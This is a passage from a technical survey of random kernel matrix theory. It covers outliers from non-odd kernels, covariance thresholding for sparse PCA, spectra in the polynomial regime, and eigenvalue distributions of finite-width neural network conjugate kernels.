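Fan and Montanari proved a result for odd kernels, those with k(−x) = −k(x). If k is also continuously differentiable, its slope grows at most exponentially, and the data are normal, then the operator norm converges almost surely to the edge of the limiting histogram. If also a ≥ 0, the largest eigenvalue converges to the right edge. The theorem does not cover the sign kernel, which is odd, because it has a jump.

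The factor n^(1/4) came from using the trace of the fourth power, as in El Karoui's proof. With the l-th power, the loss is only n^(1/l), which is close to 1 when l is a large multiple of log n. Fan and Montanari bound such a trace for polynomial kernels by comparing it, term by term, with the trace for a linear-plus-noise matrix. They then approximate a general odd k by an odd polynomial and show that the difference has a small norm. *Extremal Eigenvalues of Random Kernel Matrices with Polynomial Scaling* (Kogan, Nandy and Huang, 2024) proves a similar result for larger sample sizes.

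Kernels that are not odd can produce outliers that have nothing to do with any structure in the data. Let a_2 be the second Hermite coefficient of k. For polynomial k, Fan and Montanari show that the kernel matrix is the sum of a matrix whose norm converges to the edge of the bulk and the matrix

(a_2/(p√2))·(v1' + 1v'), with v_i = (|X_i|² − p)/√p.

This second matrix has rank at most two, and its nonzero eigenvalues converge to

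±a_2·c·√((μ_4 − 1)/2),

where μ_4 is the fourth moment of a coordinate. For normal data μ_4 = 3, so the eigenvalues are ±a_2c. For coordinates of +1 and −1, μ_4 = 1 and the extra matrix vanishes.

Their simulation uses k = h_2 + h_3 with p = 1,000 and n = 10,000. Here a = 0 and ν = 2, so the limiting histogram is a semicircle that ends at ±8.94. The extra matrix has eigenvalues near ±10. If we treat it as independent of the rest, the formula for a low-rank term added to semicircle noise puts the outliers near ±12. The simulated spectrum has two eigenvalues outside the semicircle, one on each side. By the same formula, a kernel with a = 0 produces such outliers on normal data only if c > ν/a_2², which is 2 in this example, so with as many points as dimensions the two eigenvalues would stay inside the bulk.

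The corresponding eigenvectors combine the all-ones vector with v, so they show only which points are longer than average. An analyst could easily mistake them for principal components, and Fan and Montanari recommend caution with kernels that are not odd. Using cosines removes the differences in length. Dubova and colleagues remark that this version appears to have fewer outliers but do not prove it.

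### Thresholding a covariance matrix

The norm theorem came out of sparse principal component analysis, a problem in statistics. Here each "point" is a variable, and its p coordinates are its values in p independent observations. So n is the number of variables, and the Gram matrix XX'/p is their sample covariance matrix. Suppose the true covariance matrix is I + λvv', where v is a unit vector with only s nonzero entries, all of the same size. The task is to determine whether the spike λvv' is present and which variables belong to it.

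In this model the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition is at λ = √c, and ordinary principal component analysis fails below it. But that method, which relies on the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix, doesn't use the fact that v has few nonzero entries.

*Do semidefinite relaxations solve sparse PCA up to the information limit?* (2013) proposed a simple method called covariance thresholding, which sets every covariance smaller than τ/√p to zero and then computes the top eigenvector. Deshpande and Montanari (2013), in *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding*, proved that when n and p are proportional, a version of this method finds the right variables for s up to a constant times √p. An older method, which keeps only the variables with the largest sample variances, works for s up to about √(p/log n). There is evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can go far beyond √p, although exhaustive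 search could.

The hardest cases within reach therefore have s of order √p. The spike's covariances, ±λ/s, are then of order 1/√p, the same order as the sampling noise. A threshold high enough to remove all the noise would also remove the signal, so the threshold has to be lower and leave some noise in. The thresholded noise is a kernel matrix in Cheng and Singer's scaling.

Fan and Montanari ran an experiment with n = p = 2,000, λ = 0.9 and s ≈ 13. The spike is too weak for ordinary principal component analysis because λ is below √c = 1. They applied a smoothed soft threshold and found that, over a range of thresholds, the largest eigenvalue was clearly larger with the spike than without it.

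A rough calculation for an ordinary soft threshold with τ = 2 shows why. The spike gives 78 pairs of variables a covariance of about 0.069, or 3.1 standard deviations of the noise. Chance alone pushes about 3,900 other pairs that far, so one cannot pick out the right pairs individually. But the 78 pairs form a block, and a block has a large eigenvalue. After thresholding, the noise has a = 0.046 and ν = 0.0115, and its upper edge drops from 3 to 0.23 (not counting the diagonal, which stays near 1). The covariances in the block keep more than a third of their size on average, and their contribution to its top eigenvalue only falls from about 0.83, which was far below the old edge, to 0.31, which is above the new one.

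For an odd, increasing and smooth threshold function, the theorem gives the limit of the largest eigenvalue when there is no spike. In this calculation the limit is about 1.23, and a clearly larger eigenvalue is evidence of a spike. However, the theorem does not give the size of the fluctuations around the limit, which a test with a known error rate would require. Fan and Montanari also knew of no corresponding formula for the case with a spike, so their result does not determine the best threshold or the largest detectable s.

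These guarantees also depend on the rest of the covariance matrix being the identity. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026) constructs a covariance matrix for which thresholding changes the top eigenvector, even after allowing for sampling error.

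## What happens when samples far outnumber dimensions?

In El Karoui's limit, the quadratic part of a kernel ends up on the diagonal because there are about p²/2 products of two coordinates and far fewer points. Once n is of order p², there are too many points for them to be nearly orthogonal in the space of these products, and the quadratic part changes the shape of the spectrum. This section covers the polynomial regime, in which n/p^ℓ tends to a positive constant κ for a fixed power ℓ. The running example is p = 100 and n = 10,000, so ℓ = 2 and κ = 1.

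### One Gram matrix for each degree

Suppose first that the points are uniformly distributed on the sphere of radius √p. A spherical harmonic of degree k is a polynomial of degree k, restricted to the sphere, that is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. For each k, we can choose N_k harmonics of degree k that have mean square one and are uncorrelated with each other, and every harmonic of degree k is a linear combination of these.

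The harmonics of degree 1 are the p coordinates. Those of degree 2 include, up to scaling, the products of two different coordinates and the differences between two squared coordinates. In general, N_k is about p^k/k!.

These functions are useful because of a classical identity. Let Y_k(x) be the vector of the N_k harmonics at the point x. Then Y_k(x)'Y_k(y)/N_k depends only on t = x'y/p, and it equals a polynomial Q_k(t), known as a Gegenbauer polynomial, with Q_k(1) = 1. The first three are

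Q_0(t) = 1, Q_1(t) = t, Q_2(t) = (pt² − 1)/(p − 1).

If we expand the kernel function as f = w_0Q_0 + w_1Q_1 + w_2Q_2 + ..., the kernel matrix becomes

M = w_0G_0 + w_1G_1 + w_2G_2 + ...,

where G_k has the entries Q_k(X_i'X_j/p). Each G_k is an ordinary Gram matrix, but of n points in N_k dimensions. For smooth f, the weight w_k tends to the Taylor coefficient f^(k)(0)/k! as p grows.

The entries of Y_k(X_i) are uncorrelated but not independent, since they are functions of the same p numbers. If we treat them as independent noise anyway, the eigenvalues of G_k follow the Marchenko-Pastur law with ratio n/N_k. The nonzero ones then lie between (1 − √(n/N_k))² and (1 + √(n/N_k))². The table gives these ranges for the example.

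| Degree k | Dimensions N_k | n/N_k | Nonzero eigenvalues of G_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 81 to 121 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 1.98 | 0.17 to 5.80 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 0.058 | 0.58 to 1.54 |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 0.0023 | 0.91 to 1.10 |

For k < ℓ, there are far more points than feature dimensions, so G_k has only N_k nonzero eigenvalues, all close to n/N_k, which grows like p^(ℓ−k). For k = ℓ, the number of points is proportional to the number of feature dimensions, and G_ℓ has a Marchenko-Pastur bulk with ratio ℓ!κ. For k > ℓ, there are so many feature dimensions that the feature vectors of different points are almost orthogonal, and G_k approaches the identity.

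### Smooth kernels

Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, proves this picture for El Karoui's scaling, with points drawn uniformly from the sphere or with coordinates of +1 and −1. When n is of order p^ℓ, the kernel matrix approaches

w_0G_0 + ... + w_ℓG_ℓ + (w_(ℓ+1) + w_(ℓ+2) + ...)·I

in operator norm, and the eigenvalue histogram of G_ℓ converges to the Marchenko-Pastur law. The theorem assumes that the weights below degree ℓ are not too small and that some weight remains above it. For ±1 coordinates, the harmonics of degree k are simply the products of k different coordinates, so N_2 is 4,950 when p = 100.

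The dependence among the harmonics is the main difficulty. The leave-one-out argument uses independence only to show that the quadratic forms Y_ℓ(x)'A·Y_ℓ(x)/N_ℓ are close to their means when A does not depend on x. Misiakiewicz checks this directly, using the fact that the harmonics are low-degree polynomials.

El Karoui's theorem for such data is the case ℓ = 1. The degree-0 part is the constant term, the degree-1 part is f'(0)·XX'/p, and the remaining weights add up to υ. The small correction f''(0)/(2p) to the constant term also appears, because t² = (1 − 1/p)Q_2(t) + 1/p and the 1/p term has degree 0.

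For f(t) = e^t, the weights are close to 1, 1, 1/2, 1/6 and so on. In the example, the kernel matrix has one eigenvalue near 10,050 and 100 eigenvalues between about 82 and 122. Another 5,049 form a bulk from about 0.30 to 3.12, and the remaining 4,850 lie near 0.218, which is e − 2.5. El Karoui's shift of 0.718 is the sum of 0.5, the weight of the quadratic part, and 0.218. The quadratic part now has its own bulk, so only 0.218 still multiplies the identity. At this size, however, the cubic part is not quite a multiple of the identity. After multiplication by 1/6, its eigenvalues run from 0.10 to 0.26 instead of all lying at 0.167, so the cluster near 0.218 is visibly spread out.

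If n grows like p^1.5, no degree has a number of harmonics proportional to n. Misiakiewicz explains that earlier work had shown that the kernel matrix in this case approaches a low-rank matrix with very large eigenvalues plus a multiple of the identity, so almost all the eigenvalues gather at a single point.

As n increases with p fixed, the eigenvalues from one degree after another separate from the bulk. With a million points in 100 dimensions, the quadratic part of the exponential kernel produces 5,049 eigenvalues between about 85 and 113, and the cubic part forms the new bulk. In the limit, the kernel matrix divided by n has the eigenvalue w_k/N_k repeated N_k times for every degree k, as Koltchinskii and Giné's fixed-dimension theory predicts.

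### Steep kernels

Lu and Yau study the polynomial regime in Cheng and Singer's scaling, where the nonlinearity acts on values of order one. Their matrix A has entries g(X_i'X_j/√p)/√n off the diagonal and zeros on it. (The letter k now counts degrees, so g stands for the kernel function.) Let a_k be the Hermite coefficients of g. The degree-k part of the matrix is then close to a_kA_k, where

A_k = √(N_k/n)·(G_k − I).

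For k > ℓ, the eigenvalues of G_k − I shrink to zero, but the factor √(N_k/n) rescales them so that their distribution approaches a semicircle, as in the proportional regime. The Marchenko-Pastur edges of A_k are √(n/N_k) ± 2. In the example, the edges are −1.76 and 2.24 for the cubic part and −1.95 and 2.05 for the quartic part.

The theorem requires that n/p^ℓ differ from κ by at most order p^(−1/2), that g(ξ)² have a finite mean for standard normal ξ, and that g grow at most exponentially. Then the Stieltjes transform of A converges almost surely to the solution m of

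m·(z + a_ℓ²m/(1 + a_ℓ√(ℓ!κ)·m) + s²m) + 1 = 0,

s² = E[g(ξ)²] − a_0² − a_1² − ... − a_ℓ².

For ℓ = 1, this is Cheng and Singer's equation after a change of scale. The limiting histogram is again the free convolution of a Marchenko-Pastur law and a semicircle law, but the Marchenko-Pastur part now comes from degree ℓ. The lower degrees don't affect the limiting histogram because their combined rank is only of order p^(ℓ−1).

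We can see where the terms in the equation come from by treating the harmonics as independent again. Each degree k then contributes

a_k²m/(1 + a_k√(n/N_k)·m)

to the expression in brackets. For k < ℓ, the ratio n/N_k tends to infinity and the contribution vanishes. For k = ℓ, the ratio tends to ℓ!κ, which gives the middle term. For k > ℓ, it tends to zero, which leaves a_k²m, and these contributions add up to s²m.

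The errors in this calculation are of order p^(−1/2), and Lu and Yau prove essentially the same rate for polynomial g. At any fixed z with positive imaginary part, the probability that the transform differs from m by more than p^(−1/2+ε) is smaller than any power of 1/p. Convergence is therefore rather slow. At p = 100 and n = 10,000, √(n/N_3) is 0.24, but the theorem sets it to zero. Keeping the contributions of all degrees in the equation, with the actual values of n/N_k, should give a better approximation at moderate p.

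An odd function g, such as the sign function, has a_2 = 0, so for ℓ = 2 its limiting bulk is a pure semicircle. For the sign kernel with 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, the bulk ends near ±1.21, and 100 eigenvalues from the linear part lie far outside it, between about 6.4 and 9.6. Lu and Yau observed the same kind of separation in simulations of the soft threshold that sets values between −1 and 1 to zero. With p = 300 and n = 13,500, the matrix had 300 outliers. They should lie between about 1.5 and 2.8 according to the formula for A_1, while the semicircle ends near 0.45.

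### Data that are not spherical

Lu and Yau's theorem also holds for normal data with Σ = I. Dubova and colleagues extended it to points whose coordinates are independent draws from any distribution with mean zero, variance one and finite moments of every order. The function g may have finitely many jumps but must be bounded on every bounded interval and grow no faster than a power of x.

Spherical harmonics are not available for general data, so the proof keeps only the products of different coordinates, such as x_1x_2 but not x_1², and shows that the rest of the matrix has a negligible effect on the histogram. Like the harmonics, these products are uncorrelated, but two products that share a coordinate are still dependent. Much of the proof bounds the effect of this dependence.

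The theorem also covers non-integer powers ℓ, for which the Marchenko-Pastur term disappears and the limit is a semicircle whose variance is the sum of a_k² over all k > ℓ. The error in the Stieltjes transform is at most about p^(−δ/2), where δ is the distance from ℓ to the nearest integer. For ℓ = 1.5, this bound is p^(−1/4). For ℓ = 1.9, it is p^(−0.05), which is still 0.5 at p = 1,000,000. The limit can be inaccurate at practical sizes. For example, p = 100 and n = 1,000 give ℓ = 1.5 exactly, but the eigenvalues of the quadratic part A_2 should run from −1.55 to 2.45 rather than from −2 to 2.

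Dubova and colleagues also give a heuristic condition for restoring the original diagonal. The diagonal's variation from point to point is negligible when the slope of g at √p is much smaller than √n. The cubic kernel meets this condition once n grows faster than p².

### The largest and smallest eigenvalues

Even when the histogram converges, a few eigenvalues could lie outside the predicted ranges. Kogan and colleagues rule this out for each degree k separately, using the products of k different coordinates in place of the harmonics. They assume that the coordinates are independent, with mean zero, variance one and moments that do not grow too fast. They prove that all the nontrivial eigenvalues of A_k lie between √(n/N_k) − 2 and √(n/N_k) + 2, up to a vanishing error. For k > ℓ, these bounds become −2 and 2.

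Fan and Montanari's method, which bounds the trace of a high power of the matrix, is not accurate enough for degrees below ℓ. There the eigenvalues are all close to the same large number, and that number, rather than the spread around it, dominates the trace. Kogan and colleagues therefore use the N_k-by-N_k matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues and remove its diagonal, which leaves mainly the spread. They then count only walks through the matrix that never immediately retrace a step. This also gives the smallest eigenvalue, which the ordinary trace method cannot do.

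One consequence is that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix for the monomial kernel t^k is bounded away from zero if n stays below p^k/k! by a fixed percentage. The feature vectors of the points are therefore linearly independent, with a quantitative margin, almost up to the number of points at which independence becomes impossible. For example, with p = 100 and 4,000 points, the matrix for t² should have a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.01.

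For a complete kernel matrix, the result is more restricted. The coordinates must be +1 or −1, and g must be analytic with at most slow exponential growth. After subtracting the parts of degree 1 to ℓ − 1, the operator norm of the remainder converges almost surely to the largest absolute value in the support of the limiting histogram. This fixes the edge farther from zero but not necessarily the other one. (The paper misprints the limiting equation, so one should use Lu and Yau's version.)

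Even these results do not locate individual eigenvalues inside the bulk. *Anisotropic Local Law for Non-Separable Sample Covariance Matrices* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for a wide class of feature vectors with dependent entries, when the number of features is proportional to the number of samples. It requires that, for a feature vector Y and every fixed matrix A, the quadratic form Y'AY differ from its mean by little more than the Frobenius norm of A. The quadratic features of a kernel violate this condition. For example, the sum of the squares of all products x_1x_b with b > 1 is nearly p·x_1², which fluctuates by order p, while the condition allows only about √p. The weaker condition that suffices for the histogram still holds, because the quadratic form is first divided by N_2, which is of order p².

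### Unequal variances in the quadratic regime

All the results so far assume that Σ = I. Pandit, Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Universality of kernel random matrices and kernel regression in the quadratic regime*, treat general covariances for n of order p² in El Karoui's scaling. Their data have the form X_i = Σ^(1/2)Y_i, as in his theorem, but the independent coordinates of Y_i must match the first eight moments of the standard normal distribution and have a bounded 90th moment. The function f needs five continuous derivatives near 0 and two near τ. Writing s² = trace(Σ²)/p² for the variance of an off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix, the approximating matrix is

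K = [f(0) − f''''(0)s⁴/8]·11' + [f'(0) + f'''(0)s²/2]·XX'/p + [f''(0)/2 + f''''(0)s²/4]·(XX'/p)^(2) + υ_2I,

υ_2 = f(τ) − f(0) − f'(0)τ − f''(0)τ²/2,

where (XX'/p)^(2) is the Gram matrix with every entry squared.

The terms with third and fourth derivatives do not appear in the second-order Taylor expansion. To see where they come from, write

t³ = (t³ − 3s²t) + 3s²t.

The bracket is the third Hermite polynomial, rescaled for a normal variable of variance s², and its kernel matrix is negligible. The last term is not negligible, because although s² is of order 1/p, it multiplies a Gram matrix whose largest eigenvalues are of order p. For the exponential kernel in the example, this term adds about 0.5 to each of the 100 eigenvalues of the linear part. In the same way, the fourth power leaves a quadratic term and a constant.

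Pandit and colleagues bound the operator norm of M − K by a multiple of p^(−1/12), with probability at least 1 − O(p^(−1/2)). They also find the limiting eigenvalue histogram for diagonal Σ with f''(0) ≠ 0. It has the same shape as the histogram for a Gram matrix in about p²/2 dimensions whose variances are the products of pairs of eigenvalues of Σ. For example, if half the coordinates have variance 0.5 and half have 1.5, a quarter of the products equal 0.25, half equal 0.75 and a quarter equal 2.25. The largest variance among the quadratic features is then 9 times the smallest, compared with 3 times for the original coordinates.

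### Higher powers and the choice of polynomials

Kaushik and colleagues study normal data with any covariance matrix Σ. They scale Σ so that its largest eigenvalue is 1 and use D = trace(Σ) as the effective dimension. For example, 1,000 coordinates have an effective dimension of 190 if 100 of them have variance 1 and the others have variance 0.1. The kernel is f(X_i'X_j/D), and n can be of order D^q for any power q, including non-integers.

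A polynomial kernel of degree ⌊2q⌋, the largest integer not above 2q, is always enough. As in the proportional regime, this follows from a simple bound on the Frobenius norm of the off-diagonal k-th powers, which is now at most of order D^(q−k/2) and so tends to zero for k > 2q. For data on the sphere, degree ⌊q⌋ suffices. For normal data, the 2025 theorem lowers the degree from ⌊2q⌋ to ⌊4q/3⌋, with a multiple of the identity added as usual. The theorem assumes that f has ⌊2q⌋ + 1 continuous derivatives near 0 and satisfies a Lipschitz condition near 1.

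| Power q | Simple bound ⌊2q⌋ | 2025 theorem ⌊4q/3⌋ | Sphere ⌊q⌋ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

The theorem gives the same degree as El Karoui's result at q = 1 and as Pandit and colleagues' result at q = 2. For q = 2, the printed bound gives an error of order D^(−1/4), up to logarithms, while the accompanying text gives D^(−1/2). Even the slower rate, D^(−1/4), is a large improvement on p^(−1/12).

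The fraction 4/3 comes from a norm bound on matrices of Hermite polynomials. Kaushik and colleagues expand the powers between ⌊4q/3⌋ and ⌊2q⌋ in these polynomials, keep the low-degree terms and bound the others. For Σ = I, the matrix with off-diagonal entries given by the k-th Hermite polynomial of X_i'X_j/√p has norm at most of order √n + n·p^(−k/4), again up to logarithms. This matrix enters the kernel matrix with a factor of p^(−k/2), so for n = p^q the two terms of the bound become p^((q−k)/2) and p^(q−3k/4). The first tends to zero when k > q, as on the sphere, but the second does so only when k > 4q/3.

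This second term is necessary because Hermite polynomials are orthogonal only for a normal variable of variance exactly one. Given X_i, the variance of X_i'X_j/√p is |X_i|²/p, which varies slightly between points. The unnormalised fourth Hermite polynomial, x⁴ − 6x² + 3, therefore has conditional mean 3(|X_i|²/p − 1)² instead of zero, and its overall mean is 6/p. In the kernel t⁴, this adds about 6/p³ to every off-diagonal entry, which gives an eigenvalue of about 6n/p³. At n = p³, this eigenvalue stays at about 6 as p grows, so we cannot drop the degree-4 Hermite term even though q is only 3.

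Gegenbauer polynomials avoid this problem on the sphere. If x and z are fixed and y is uniformly distributed on the sphere, the mean of Q_k(x'y/p)·Q_k(y'z/p) is exactly Q_k(x'z/p)/N_k. Let L be the expected operator norm of G_k − I. This identity and the general bound of Kaushik and colleagues imply that L² is at most of order (n/N_k)(L + 1), up to logarithms. Hence L is at most of order n/N_k + √(n/N_k), up to logarithms, which vanishes for every k > q. The original proof of this fact used a long combinatorial argument.

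The same polynomials work for normal data with Σ = I if one first writes each point as its length times a unit vector, which are independent. Kaushik and colleagues expand the kernel in Gegenbauer polynomials of the angle between two points, with coefficients that depend on the two lengths, and this lowers the degree to ⌊q⌋. For a general covariance matrix, the points divided by a suitable length lie on an ellipsoid instead of a sphere. Kaushik and colleagues expect ⌊q⌋ to be the right degree there too, but the ellipsoid's counterparts to the Q_k are not known.

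## What does finite network width add?

The kernel of an infinitely wide layer is an average over all possible neurons. A real layer has only N of them. Let s_j be the vector of the n values that neuron j takes on the data, σ(w_j·X_1), ..., σ(w_j·X_n). The conjugate kernel of the layer is

K = (s_1s_1' + ... + s_Ns_N')/N.

For fixed data, the s_j are independent draws of one random vector s, and the mean of ss' is the infinite-width kernel matrix M. So K is a sample covariance matrix in which the neurons are the observations and the data points are the dimensions. Like any sample covariance matrix, it is close to its mean in operator norm only if there are many more observations than dimensions.

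For example, take σ(x) = |x|, centred and rescaled to variance one, with n = p = N = 1,000. A typical entry of K differs from the matching entry of M by about 0.03, but the eigenvalues of K spread from 0 to 4, while almost all those of M are near 1. Wang and Zhu (2021) prove in *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices* that the operator norm of K − M is of order √(n/N) when N is at least n. About 100 neurons are enough to estimate a typical entry to within 0.1, whatever n is, but this layer needs about 100 neurons per data point to estimate all the eigenvalues to within 0.2.

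Finite width has an effect even when the activation is linear. Fan and Wang point out that an infinitely wide layer with σ(x) = x reproduces the Gram matrix of the inputs, but a layer whose width is proportional to n adds noise to it.

### A quartic equation with two parameters

In 2017, Pennington and Worah gave the first formula for the eigenvalue histogram in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*. They assumed that the data and weights are independent normal variables, that n, p and N grow in proportion, and that the activation has mean zero. The limiting histogram depends on the activation only through E[σ(ξ)²] and the squared average slope, E[σ'(ξ)]². These equal υ + a_1² and a_1², so they carry the same information as the linear and identity weights of the infinite-width kernel.

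Write ρ = n/N. In the notation used here, the Stieltjes transform m of K satisfies

1 + zm = υ·sm + a_1²·sm/(1 + c·a_1²·sm), with s = 1 − ρ − ρzm.

Here s is a number, not the vector of neuron values. Clearing the fraction gives an equation of degree four in m. As N/n tends to infinity, s tends to 1 and the equation becomes the one for El Karoui's bulk. If the activation is linear, υ = 0 and the degree drops to three. This case was already known, since the feature matrix is then a product of two Gaussian matrices. If a_1 = 0, the equation reduces to the Marchenko-Pastur equation with ratio n/N.

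The second moment shows where the spread comes from. The average squared eigenvalue of K is

(υ + a_1²)²·(1 + n/N) + c·a_1⁴.

The term with c = n/p comes from the random inner products of the data, and the term with n/N comes from the random choice of neurons.

Pennington and Worah were most interested in activations with a_1 = 0. For these activations, if N = p, the features have the same eigenvalue histogram as the raw data. They conjectured that this holds through any number of layers, and suggested that it might speed up early training, as batch normalisation does. In simulations, they compared the tenth-layer histogram with the prediction for the first layer, using rectifiers with various slopes on the negative side. As the width grew, the difference vanished only for the centred absolute value.

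Pennington and Worah also computed how well ridge regression on the N features can memorise random labels. Without a penalty, the training error depends only on the rank of the feature matrix. It is 1 − N/n for a nonlinear layer with N < n and zero for a wider one, while a linear layer with N > p cannot get below 1 − p/n. With a penalty, activations with a smaller linear part memorise better. For n = N = 2p, features of variance one and a penalty of 0.1, their equation gives training errors of 0.16 for the centred absolute value, 0.23 for centred ReLU and 0.52 for the identity, as fractions of the labels' variance. They took this as a sign of greater expressive power, but a layer with a_1 = 0 memorises well because it makes the points nearly orthogonal, which also removes most of the information about which points are similar.

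### Fixed data and the Marchenko-Pastur map

Around the same time, *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks* (Louart, Liao and Couillet, 2017) treated the data as fixed. It assumes only that the Gram matrix has bounded operator norm, that σ is Lipschitz (which includes ReLU), and that each weight is a Lipschitz function of a normal variable. Its key lemma shows that, for a fixed matrix A of bounded norm, s'As/n is close to trace(MA)/n with high probability, because s is a Lipschitz function of the weights. This concentration is enough even though the entries of s are strongly dependent, since the proof of the Marchenko-Pastur equation uses independence only to obtain concentration of this kind.

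The rest of the argument removes one neuron at a time. Let K_j be the conjugate kernel without neuron j. A standard identity gives

(K − zI)^(−1)·s_j = (K_j − zI)^(−1)·s_j/(1 + δ), with δ = s_j'(K_j − zI)^(−1)s_j/N.

By the lemma, δ is nearly the same for every neuron. Each s_js_j' therefore acts like M/(1 + δ), and on average (K − zI)^(−1) is close to

(M/(1 + δ) − zI)^(−1).

Taking the trace and eliminating δ gives

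m = ∫ dν(x) / (x(1 − ρ − ρzm) − z),

where ν is the eigenvalue histogram of M. The operation that turns ν into the histogram with transform m is called the Marchenko-Pastur map with ratio ρ. It describes what happens to the eigenvalues of any covariance matrix when one estimates it from a limited number of observations.

El Karoui's theorem gives the eigenvalue histogram of M, which is a Marchenko-Pastur law scaled by a_1² and shifted by υ. Finite width adds a second step, the map with ratio n/N, which spreads the histogram out further. The table shows the bulk for n = p and activations with mean zero and variance one.

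| Width N | x | ReLU, centred | \|x\|, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0 to 6.75 | 0 to 5.77 | 0 to 4 |
| 2n | 0 to 5.55 | 0.04 to 4.64 | 0.09 to 2.91 |
| 10n | 0 to 4.37 | 0.18 to 3.55 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| 100n | 0 to 4.04 | 0.25 to 3.24 | 0.81 to 1.21 |
| infinite | 0 to 4 | 0.27 to 3.20 | all near 1 |

Finite width affects the lower edge of the spectrum most. For an infinitely wide ReLU layer, the eigenvalues stay above 0.27, which guarantees a minimum speed for gradient descent on the output weights. The lower edge drops to 0.04 when N = 2n, and there is no such guarantee when N = n. If N is smaller than n, at least n − N eigenvalues are exactly zero.

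Louart and colleagues point out that M can depend on more than the mean and variance of the weights. They give examples in which a poor choice of activation or weight distribution leaves the network unable to separate two simple Gaussian classes. They prove a limit for the training error but derive the limit for the test error only heuristically.

### A linear part plus noise

The quartic equation also holds for some data and weights that are not Gaussian. Benigni and Péché (2019), in *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices*, proved this when the entries are independent with thin tails and the activation is analytic with derivatives that do not grow too fast. Such activations include tanh and smooth versions of ReLU.

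Their proof shows why two parameters are enough. The trace of a power of K is a sum over closed walks that alternate between data points and neurons. The walks that contribute in the limit form trees of cycles, joined at single vertices. In a cycle of length two, the walk visits the same pair (i, j) twice in a row, which gives a factor σ(w_j·X_i)² with mean E[σ(ξ)²]. In a longer cycle, each pair appears only once, so only the linear part of σ contributes to the average, and a cycle of length 2k gives a factor a_1^(2k). No other property of σ affects the trace at leading order.

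The same limit arises from a much simpler matrix. In *A note on the Pennington-Worah distribution*, Péché (2019) related it to "information plus noise" matrices, which are a signal matrix plus independent noise. For the eigenvalue histogram, one can replace the feature σ(w_j·X_i) by

a_0 + a_1·(w_j·X_i) + √υ·Z_ij,

where the Z_ij are independent standard normal variables. For ReLU this is 0.399 + 0.5·(w_j·X_i) + 0.301·Z_ij. This replacement is known as Gaussian equivalence. It doesn't hold entry by entry, since about half the ReLU features are exactly zero and none are negative.

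Over the n data points, the nonlinear part of σ resembles independent noise of variance υ, because it is uncorrelated with the linear part and its values at two nearly orthogonal data points have a covariance of only order 1/p.

The noise contributes the term υZZ'/N to K. Each neuron has its own noise, so widening the layer averages it out, and the term tends to υI as N/n grows. But at N = n, the term's eigenvalues run from 0 to 4υ.

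The equivalence can extend to outliers. Dabo and Male (2024), in *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices*, quote a version in which all the eigenvalues approach those of the simpler matrix if the entries of the data and the weights have zero third moment and one adds an explicit rank-two matrix. (Their noise term should be divided by the square root of the number of data points, not of the input dimension.) Such rank-two terms arise because the data points and the weight vectors differ slightly in length, which changes the mean of the second-degree part.

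Dabo and Male's theorem, for odd polynomials, splits the noise by Hermite degree, and the parts from different degrees behave like independent Gaussian matrices. If one layer applies h_3 and another applies h_5 to the same w_j·X_i, the two sets of features act like independent noise, even though w_j·X_i determines both. The theorem also allows the variances of the weights and data to differ from entry to entry, in which case the strengths of the linear and noise parts vary by entry too.

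### Several layers

Benigni and Péché proved Pennington and Worah's conjecture for bounded analytic activations with a_1 = 0, such as cos x minus its mean. For these activations, the conjugate kernel of every layer has a Marchenko-Pastur limit whose ratio is n divided by that layer's width, so the widths of earlier layers don't affect the limit.

Fan and Wang's theorem covers activations with a linear part too. The activation must be centred and normalised and have two bounded derivatives, and the weights are normal. With t_ij = X_i'X_j/p, the data must satisfy the following conditions:

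- Every |t_ij| with i ≠ j and every |t_ii − 1| is at most ε, where ε·n^(1/4) tends to zero.
- The Gram matrix has bounded operator norm.
- The sum of (t_ii − 1)² stays bounded.

For independent normal coordinates, ε is about √(log p/p), far smaller than the first condition requires. El Karoui's argument for the histogram needs the same condition. This condition allows unequal variances, some mixtures of Gaussian classes, and smooth nonlinear functions of independent variables, so the histogram μ_0 of the input Gram matrix can be far from a Marchenko-Pastur law.

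Let b = E[σ'(ξ)], let N_l be the width of layer l, and let μ_l be the limiting histogram of its conjugate kernel. To get μ_l from μ_(l−1), replace every eigenvalue λ by 1 − b² + b²λ, then apply the Marchenko-Pastur map with ratio n/N_l:

μ_l = MP map of (1 − b²) + b²·μ_(l−1).

Each step repeats the single-layer argument. Once the features of layer l − 1 are fixed, the neurons of layer l are independent draws. Their covariance over the data points is close to (1 − b²)I + b²K_(l−1), because the features of different points stay nearly orthogonal at every layer.

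The map leaves the mean of the eigenvalues at 1. If V_l is their variance, the recursion gives

V_l = b⁴·V_(l−1) + n/N_l.

In an infinitely wide network, the last term is absent and the eigenvalues concentrate around 1 as depth grows. At finite width, every layer adds new noise. If all layers have the same width, the variance of the eigenvalues tends to (n/N)/(1 − b⁴) with depth. Deep in the network, most of the spread comes from this noise rather than from the data.

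Fan and Wang tested the theorem on n = 3,000 normal points in p = 1,000 dimensions, with five layers of 6,000 neurons and a rescaled arctangent as the activation. The predicted and simulated histograms agreed closely. In the Gram matrix, two thirds of the eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between 0.54 and 7.46. With infinite width, five layers would move the zeros to about 0.20, still separate from the rest. In the simulated network, the two groups merge and the histogram widens with depth. The variance formula also predicts this widening. For this activation b² is about 0.956, so the variance rises from 3 to about 4.0 over five layers, while at infinite width it would fall to 1.9.

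*Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) extends the analysis to deep networks with Lipschitz activations, including centred ReLU, and approximates the whole inverse matrix (K − zI)^(−1), not just its trace. It describes the singular values of each layer's feature matrix by a rectangular free convolution, the analogue of free additive convolution for non-square matrices. The two matrices added are the linear part and the noise.

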